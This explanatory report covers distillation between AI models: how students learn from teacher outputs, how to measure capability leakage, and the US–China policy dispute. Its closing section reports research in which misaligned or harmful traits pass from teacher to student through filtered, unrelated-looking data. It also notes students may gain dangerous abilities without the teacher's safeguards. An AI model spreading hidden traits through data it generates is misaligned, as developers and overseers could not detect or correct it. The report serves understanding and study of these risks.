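# Whether teaching between AI models spreads frontier capabilities, and how it could be governed

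## How one AI model teaches another

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Its original purpose was to save money, since a small model trained on a large model's answers can often do much of the same work and is cheaper to run. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, credits the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used large models to generate data and trained small classifiers on it. A company can now send questions to a rival's model over the internet, keep the answers and train its own model on them. Governments and laboratories disagree about how much of a leading model's ability can be transferred this way.

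Part of the answer lies in how developers build a language model, and where in that process a teacher's outputs come in.

### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

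Most developers keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one of its model families. In the first stage, pre-training, the developers run a huge body of text through the model (up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3) and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model has a broad command of language and facts but is a poor assistant. A shorter stage, midtraining, continues on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering.

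Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and the training process rewards the good ones, such as those whose final answer passes an automatic check. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for pre-training, midtraining and a brief stage on long documents, and about nine for post-training.

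A teacher model's outputs mostly enter a student's training in the later stages. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in post-training models now write new prompts, answer them, label preferences, filter out bad examples and check answers for reinforcement learning. Text that a model writes, rewrites or filters for such purposes is called synthetic data. Olmo 3's training data includes model-written reasoning in both midtraining and supervised fine-tuning. A developer that distils therefore still needs a pre-trained model to start from, either its own or one that someone else has released.

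A model's output can also enter another model's training earlier, though less directly. *The distillation panic*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes how developers use a GPT model's output to train a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, and then train a new model on that text. The essay's example is olmOCR, which prepared the scientific papers in Olmo 3's pre-training data. It is unclear whether the final model counts as "distilled from GPT", and the essay leaves the question open.

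### Distillation in the strict sense

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Hinton and colleagues noticed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. These ratios reflect what the model has learned about which things resemble each other. So they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, not just its top answer.

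Very small probabilities have little effect on training, so the method first flattens them with a "temperature" $T$. If $z_i$ is the logit for option $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Higher values of $T$ move probability from the favourite towards the other options. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes in one line:

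$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\!\left(y,\, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum over all options of $P_{\text{teacher}} \log (P_{\text{teacher}}/P_{\text{student}})$, and it equals zero when the two match exactly. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the known correct answer $y$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances copying the teacher against getting the answer right. Raising the temperature scales the first part's effect on the student's weights by about $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ corrects for this. Hinton and colleagues wrote the first part as a cross-entropy too, but that differs from the KL version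 only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so both versions train the student identically.

Suppose a vocabulary holds just three words and the text so far is "She poured the tea into a". Here are a teacher's probabilities for the next word and those of two possible students:

| Next word | Teacher | Teacher at $T=2$ | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
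| mug | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Student B assigns "shoe" nine times the probability of "mug". If the developer has only the teacher's answer, "cup", both students have the same loss, about 0.11 ($-\ln 0.90$), so the training signal doesn't distinguish them. With the full probabilities, the KL term is zero for Student A and about 0.18 for Student B. At $T=2$, including the factor of four, Student B's KL term rises to about 0.65. A real vocabulary often has more than 100,000 entries, and training compares the probabilities at every token of every response.

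Early experiments suggest how much a student model can learn from a teacher's probabilities. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the first small network had none of the usual protection against overfitting. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose the correction using the test set, but the student had never trained on a 3 and had learned about the digit from the teacher's probabilities for images of the other nine.

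### What an API returns

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all of these probabilities. That includes the model's developer and, for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it. Most leading American models are available only through an API, which lets customers send a prompt and receive a reply. If the reply is plain text, the student's developer has no $P_{\text{teacher}}$ to put into the formula, so the first term drops out.

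What remains is to treat the teacher's text as the correct answer and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on it. Kim and Rush worked out this version for whole sentences in 2016, and *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls it the dominant approach where only text is available. For a prompt $s$ and a teacher's response made up of tokens $u_1, u_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log P_{\text{student}}(u_j \mid s, u_1, \dots, u_{j-1})$$

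Most public argument uses "distillation" in this loose sense. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better term, since an API does not expose what distillation in the technical sense needs.

Some models are partial exceptions. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, would return log probabilities on request, though only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Access is more limited for newer reasoning models. According to an error message quoted by a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models do not support the feature, although GPT-5.1 still returned some values. Even a full set of probabilities would be awkward to use across companies, because strict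 distillation often requires teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives this as part of the reason the method does well within a single laboratory's model family.

Text-only access, which withholds the teacher's probabilities, makes teaching slower and more expensive but does not prevent it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an American AI company, points out that responses sampled from the teacher give an unbiased estimate of its probabilities and lead to the same training objective. In the tea example, a hundred requests would return "cup" about ninety times, "mug" about nine times and "shoe" perhaps once. With enough samples, the student's developer can closely estimate the probabilities. But in long responses, almost every token follows a passage that will never occur again, so the student sees one sampled token where the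 strict method would supply the whole distribution.

### The channels of teaching

The simplest way for one model to teach another is through synthetic text, such as answers to prompts. The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's responses, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. These datasets have grown quickly, from 52,000 prompts and around 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to 1.2 million prompts and around 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

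Much of that growth comes from training on reasoning traces and agent transcripts. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. An agent transcript records a longer job, such as repairing a program, with each command, result and change of plan. Developers use both in supervised fine-tuning just as they use answers, but the student trains on the method as well as the result. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on traces from its own R1. Many providers of closed models hide the full traces, which gives open-weight models an advantage as teachers.

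Explanations, grades and feedback work differently, because the teacher can respond to the student's own work. It may pick the better of two attempts, score an attempt against a list of criteria or explain a mistake. A large part of the appeal is that a model's judgements are cheaper than a person's. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs from one dollar to more than ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent.

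The most intensive form is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won. Training on a teacher's responses is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a beginner gets stuck. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves. The score for a token is usually the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's, so this method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer can normally get only written scores and comments from a closed model.

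Whatever form the feedback takes, reinforcement learning requires the student model to generate its own attempts, which a rival's API cannot supply. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power, according to Interconnects.

### Help in the conversation and help in the weights

A strong model can also help a weaker one without any training. If a user pastes a strong model's explanation into a weaker model's prompt, the weaker model may well solve a problem it would otherwise fail. However, its weights do not change, so the help does not carry over to later conversations unless someone supplies the explanation again, for example from a saved file.

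Training changes the student model's weights, so the student keeps what it learned without further contact with the teacher, and so does every copy of it. If the student's developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Cutting off a customer's account therefore immediately ends any help that requires access to the teacher, but it does not reverse training that has already happened.

Developers can train a model to show a behaviour without the hint that first prompted it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor did this with its coding model Composer 2.5. During training, Cursor inserted a hint about the desired behaviour into the model's context. The model with the hint then acted as teacher to the same model without it, until the behaviour appeared unprompted.

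### An ordinary practice and a political dispute

Cursor is one of many developers that distil their own models. Google trained Gemma 3 using a larger teacher model. DeepSeek-V4 began as separate experts in different fields, which DeepSeek then distilled into one model, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers. Alibaba reported that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning for its smaller Qwen3 models, in about a tenth of the processor time. In a post accusing three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models". Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly", so distilling a competitor's models is not limited to Chinese laboratories.

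Distillation became a policy dispute because it touches both commercial contracts and American limits on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Chinese developers can also use answers bought from American models in place of computing power they cannot buy, which could weaken the chip controls. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a student model may acquire dangerous abilities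 without the teacher's safeguards. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls the American allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too. LawAI, a legal research group, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The two governments disagree less about the technique itself than about permission, the means of access and how much Chinese developers have gained.

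## Deciding what counts as a leak and how to measure it

Saying that a student model has gained from a teacher model can mean at least four things. The student may score better on a particular test. It may have gained broad ability that carries over to tasks unlike its training questions. Its developer may have saved time or money. Or the student may be able to do something dangerous that it could not do before. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the others are false.

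### What each claim needs

A claim about one test is the easiest to support. It requires comparing the student's scores before and after training, using the same questions and scoring, over enough training runs to rule out luck.

Measuring broad ability requires tests that played no part in the training. *ActionOPD* (2026), a paper on teaching models to work as agents, trained its students in two collections of simulated environments and tested them on four other benchmarks. They averaged 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points higher than their untrained versions. This is fair evidence that the students improved somewhat broadly at agent tasks, but not that they improved at mathematics or chemistry.

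How much a developer saves by distilling another model depends on what it would otherwise have done. It might have used a free open-weight teacher, paid people to write examples or trained for longer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that analysts should compare a distiller's assumed budget with its "next-best alternative", such as training a comparable model from scratch. If a free teacher would have worked almost as well, the saving is small, even if the model's scores rose a lot.

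How dangerous a student model is depends on the level of capability it reaches, not on how much it gained. A two-point rise that takes a model over a threshold can matter more than a thirty-point rise that leaves it harmless. Failing a capability test is also weak evidence that a model is safe. According to *The Elicitation Game*, developers and researchers have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

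### Gap recovered

Ten points on an easy test and ten on a hard one are difficult to compare, so researchers often express a gain as a share of the distance to the teacher. If $S_0$ is the student's score before teaching, $S_1$ its score afterwards and $T$ the teacher's score, then

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{T - S_0}$$

Zero means the student gained nothing, and 100% means it caught up. The formula adapts one that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the reverse case, in which a weak model teaches a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that 100% in that version means the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

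The ratio becomes erratic when the gap is small. One experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) had a starting score of 11.4%, a top score of 19.6% and a result of 16.8%, so it recovered 5.4 of the 8.2 points, or about 66% of the gap. But each point of accuracy changed the ratio by about 12 percentage points, and other versions of the training gave figures from 7% to 127%. A report of gap recovered should always include all three scores.

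A test may also leave the student too little room to improve. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, automated judges of computer code gave the model about 0.96 out of 1 even before this training. For one judge, two runs of the same training differed by about a fifth of the room left for improvement. The paper recommends publishing the baseline, the result of each run and a measure of uncertainty based on comparing the models question by question.

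The size of a measured leak also depends on how many requests the student's developer sends to the teacher. Libon and colleagues tested a teacher whose provider had deliberately corrupted its outputs. With a fixed pool of questions, the student's accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of requests to four times the number of questions. Any figure for gap recovered should therefore be reported with the number of questions and the number of requests.

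### What to compare the student with

The obvious comparison is with the untrained student, but researchers often mismeasure its score. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They found that most had understated the starting model's score, and that in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under a proper test. Better prompts, recommended settings and more careful reading of the answers could produce the same gains without any training. Understating the starting score, $S_0$, inflates both the raw gain and the gap recovered.

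A second student should train on the same questions with only their final answers. It gets the same practice and learns what kind of answer the test requires, so any further improvement in the main student comes from the teacher's reasoning steps.

Another comparison model should train on its own outputs, because training can raise scores even without another model's answers. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions from a model and fine-tuned that model on them without checking whether they were right. Six models from three families improved substantially at coding. If a developer had used a rival model's answers instead, an observer could easily have credited the rival with the whole gain.

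Comparing the student with one taught by a peer model or an ordinary open-weight model shows whether the teacher's strength mattered. The evidence on teacher strength is mixed. In *ActionOPD*, the stronger of two teachers produced better students. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing the teacher with either of two stronger ones, under matched conditions, lowered the student's score. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. Most students improved, but on some tasks at least one scored lower than it had before distillation. An analyst therefore can't infer the size of a leak from the quality of the teacher.

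### An experiment with frontier traces

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about defences against distillation, reports a small experiment that includes several of these controls. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model from Meta with about three billion parameters, and the teachers were three commercial models. The two tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. A typical GSM8K question asks how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight if passengers may use only three-quarters of each row.

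| Training given to the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Traces from an open 7-billion-parameter model | about 57% | about 15% |

On GSM8K, training on GPT traces raised the score by 54.02 points, while training on questions and answers alone raised it by 2.67. The traces therefore account for 51.35 points, or about 95% of the gain. On MATH, the best teacher was Claude, which raised the score by 15.32 points. Training on questions and answers alone raised it by 10.24, so the traces account for about a third of the gain. With Gemini as the teacher, the traces account for only about 8% of the gain on MATH.

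The results on GSM8K probably differ because a student trained only on answers learns to reply without working through the problem, and small models do this badly when a problem takes several steps. The student trained on traces saw examples of the steps written out.

The experiment is good evidence that worked solutions from commercial models contain something a student can use beyond the final answers, but poor evidence that frontier ability leaked. The last row of the table comes from the paper's main experiment, in which the same student learned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a free model itself made by distillation. The student did about as well as it did with commercial teachers, so a developer would have gained almost nothing here by paying for GPT or Claude.

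The final scores are also low. The instruction-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter model scores 77.7% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, according to Meta's model card on an NVIDIA page. The students were tested with different prompts, but a developer who downloaded that version would probably have had a better model than any of them.

The near-zero starting scores are also suspect. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B with one worked example in the prompt. The model answered 25% to 33% of MATH questions correctly, depending on the difficulty level, which is more than the student did after training on Claude's traces. On GSM8K, it answered only 4% to 16% correctly. The comparison is rough because the two papers chose and scored their questions differently, and it assumes that both used the same base version. If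 it holds, much of the apparent gain on MATH came from a baseline score that was too low, but the gain on GSM8K was mostly real.

Allouah and colleagues do not report the commercial teachers' own scores, so it is unknown how much of the gap to those teachers the students closed. With the open teacher, which scored 87.22% on GSM8K and 61.78% on MATH, the students closed about 65% of the gap on GSM8K and about 23% on MATH. The students also trained on about 5,000 questions from each benchmark's own training set. The experiment therefore supports a claim about these two tests, but not about broad ability, savings or danger.

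### Test questions in the training data

If a student has already seen the test questions, its score partly reflects memorisation. Developers usually search the training text for copies of the questions and delete them, but that does not help if the teacher memorised them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on benchmark questions and then trained students on the teachers' replies to unrelated prompts. A small Qwen student rose from 26.26% to 31.31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A student whose teacher had not trained on the benchmark stayed at 26.26%.

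Some students improved even when they trained only on number sequences the teacher had written. The evidence is weaker on GPQA, because a clean teacher's number sequences also produced a gain, and the difference of 1.52 points is three questions out of 198. The effect was larger on ARC-Challenge, another science test, at almost nine points. But that teacher had seen only the benchmark's training questions, so it passed on knowledge of the task rather than the test itself.

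One way to check whether a model has memorized a benchmark is to show it the first part of each question and see whether it can complete the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic grading, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw 60% of each problem in a popular set of 500 MATH problems. It reconstructed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Training with random rewards then raised the Qwen model's score on that set by 21.4 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer competition. Researchers still disagree about how much memorization explains these results, but a benchmark older than the model can make almost any training look useful.

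The other check is to use a fresh test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) used LiveMathBench as a control group, treating it as free of leaked questions. When distillation is suspected, the best test is one written after both the teacher and the student had finished training.

### Narrow tuning and answer formats

A student can improve at a benchmark without seeing its test questions, by practising on very similar ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as well as models trained directly on its test questions. A high score after such practice is therefore weak evidence of general progress. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes a similar point about style: a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of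 evaluations without always improving harder abilities. The remedy is to test the student on other subjects and kinds of task.

A different problem is that scoring programs may give no credit for a right answer in the wrong form. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an error of this kind in its own work. The prompt asked for the answer on a separate line, but the scoring program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the mark. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the program read the requested line first.

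*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a related effect in the Qwen mathematics model. Much of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised it to the score it had already reached before that training when tested without the chat template, the fixed text that testers had put around each question. So testers should try several formats on the untrained student, record how often it ignores the requested one, and read a sample of its "wrong" answers. They should also use a different checker from the one used in training, because a shared checker can reward the same mistake in both training and testing.

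### Ability the student already had

Even when a student model really improves on a fresh test, the teacher may have contributed little. Researchers distinguish teaching a model something new from eliciting, or bringing out, an ability it already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a model was trained on strings of random tokens with an instruction to solve the maths problem, and a coin toss decided each reward. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the training contained no mathematics.

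One way to check whether a student model already has an ability is to sample it many times before it is taught. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce within a practical number of attempts. If the student solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Training that makes such solutions common improves the student's reliability without expanding its accessible support. The check works badly on multiple-choice questions, because a hundred guesses will nearly always include the right letter.

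Another method looks at how quickly the student learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record the student's loss on each new example before training on it, and subtract the final model's average loss on test examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\,\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ when the student first sees it, and the total estimates how much generally useful information the student has absorbed. Suppose two students each start with a loss of 2.0 and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If one reaches 0.5 within ten examples, its total is at most 15, while the total for a student that improves steadily throughout is about 750. Their final scores could be identical, but the first student probably already had the capability, and training only elicited it. *Bits That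 Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. The method requires the training records, which an outside investigator will rarely have for a rival's model.

The student model's size also matters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. An experiment on a small student can therefore understate what the same traces would do for a large one. A short exchange with a strong model can also sometimes produce a large gain, even though the student's pre-training supplied most of the ability. Limiting the number of requests would do little to prevent such gains, and another teacher might have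 worked just as well.

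## Testing what a student learns from answers and synthetic text

In 2023 several research groups found that they could make a convincing chatbot for very little money by fine-tuning an existing model, such as one of Meta's LLaMA family, on answers from ChatGPT or a related OpenAI model. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example. The developers of another, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and many people in the industry concluded that companies selling closed models would soon have no advantage.

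### The imitation models of 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from a single sharing site. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

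The students did much worse on tests with known answers, such as exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and facts from Wikipedia (Natural Questions). Training on the conversations left scores flat or lowered them, and adding more conversations didn't help.

A narrower experiment worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained other students on those alone. The scores on Natural Questions were:

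| Training data | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |
| (ChatGPT itself) | 31 | 31 |

The larger student scored 11 points below ChatGPT and gained 7 of them when trained on the targeted data, but it lost 5 points when trained on the broad conversations. Format may explain part of both changes, since the test requires an exact match and a student trained on chat may give the right name within a longer answer.

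The raters were impressed because the students had learned to imitate the style of ChatGPT's answers. When Gudibande and colleagues asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, their best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its fluent, confident answer was completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time tend to miss such errors, and the study had left out coding prompts because the raters could not reliably check them. GPT-4, used as an automatic judge, showed the same preferences as the raters.

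The students' knowledge barely improved because the conversations covered so little of it. The students were fine-tuned on roughly a thousandth as much text as they were pre-trained on, and that text was spread over every subject ChatGPT's users happened to raise. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. On this view, copying a better-informed teacher can do harm, because when the teacher's answer contains a fact the student doesn't have, the student learns to guess confidently.

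### Synthetic textbooks

A month later, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) reported what looked like the opposite result in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They trained phi-1, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, to write Python code, and it solved 50.6% of HumanEval. GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks and exercises, had a published score of 47%. StarCoder, an open model about twelve times the size of phi-1, scored 33.6% after training on more than a hundred times as much distinct text.

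Some of the gain came from selecting better training data. Most code on the web is poor teaching material, because it depends on files the reader can't see or only sets options and constants. Gunasekar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, then trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to pick about 6 billion tokens out of more than 35 billion. In a 350-million-parameter model, this filtering raised the HumanEval score from 12.19% to 17.68%, with less training. Adding the synthetic textbooks, which GPT-3.5 wrote, raised it only to 20.12%, so in this test the model gained more from GPT-4's judgements about other people's code than from GPT-3.5's text.

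The synthetic text also had to cover varied material, because a model that is simply asked for a programming textbook will write much the same one each time. The group varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook, and varied the exercises by specifying the function names. This produced about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, and fine-tuning on them raised phi-1 from 29% to 50.6%.

Some exercises may have been close to the test questions, so Gunasekar and colleagues removed the 354,000 most similar to HumanEval problems and trained again. The new model scored 45.1%, keeping about three-quarters of the gain from the exercises.

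These results fit with the imitation study, because in both studies the students improved at what their data covered well. Phi-1's data had many examples from one small field, basic Python, while the ChatGPT conversations had only a few on each of many topics. The imitation study's 6,000 targeted questions are a smaller version of the phi-1 approach.

### What became of both findings

Synthetic textbooks have turned out to be useful when mixed with web text but poor as the only training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse than models trained on ordinary web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, though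 the advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. Rephrased web pages worked better, and at larger data budgets a model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone.

The same study found that text from larger models was not necessarily better than text from models with about 8 billion parameters. If that holds generally, a developer who wants rephrased text for pre-training has little reason to buy it from a frontier provider. But Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted English prose, not code or mathematics, so their results don't directly contradict phi-1's.

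Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, but reports that the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 substantially surpasses GPT-4 at answering science and mathematics questions. *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2025) found that phi-4 solved 48.3% of problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, at the first attempt, compared with 16.9% for the best of four other small models. Neither result shows how much of phi-4's ability came from its teacher's text rather than the rest of its training.

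The imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues found that a modest number of chat transcripts mostly teaches style, and that still looks right. Their broader forecast has held up less well. They expected imitation models to be "roughly upper-bounded" by their teachers and thought a provider with a large lead was fairly safe, though they warned that better ways of collecting data might change this. Developers now start from stronger base models, use datasets many times larger, and train on worked reasoning as well as answers. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, worked reasoning accounted for most of the gain on school word problems. Facts remain a weak point. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft acknowledges in its own account of phi-4 that textbook-style training can leave a model with limited factual grounding.

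### What limits the transfer

How well a student performs depends heavily on its starting point. In the imitation study, moving to a larger base model raised test scores steadily, while adding ChatGPT conversations did not. Size also matters when the training data are good. A smaller, 350-million-parameter model trained in the same way as phi-1 scored 45% on HumanEval, about six points below phi-1.

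The teacher can be a limit as well, and not only by being too weak. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this with students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Their measure is cross-entropy loss on real text, where lower is better, and their main relation is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

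Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, $D_S$ is the number of tokens used to distil it, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The teacher's size and training data don't appear, because they affected the student only through $L_T$.

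The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer, and the penalty shrinks with it. The middle part compares the teacher with what the student could have managed alone. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls but the penalty rises, because the student finds the teacher harder to copy. Past a certain point the penalty rises faster than $L_T$ falls, and a better teacher makes a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. (Since the penalty is always positive, the formula leaves no room for a student that beats its teacher, although Busbridge and colleagues did observe some.)

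For a given amount of computing power, distillation beats ordinary training under two conditions. The student's computing power or data must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough of both, ordinary training always matches distillation. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses that justify training it. A developer who has to train a teacher just to distil one student would do better to train the student directly.

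A company that distils a rival's model meets the second condition automatically, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. The first condition suggests that a developer short of computing power has the most to gain, while one with plenty would just get sooner to a level it could reach anyway. These results are only a rough guide to the disputed cases, because the students in the experiments saw the teacher's full probabilities throughout pre-training, whereas an API customer usually gets plain text and uses it in post-training. The advantage of API text probably runs out sooner.

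### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits never mentioned in its training data, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that students trained this way named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also passed on broadly harmful behaviour in this way.

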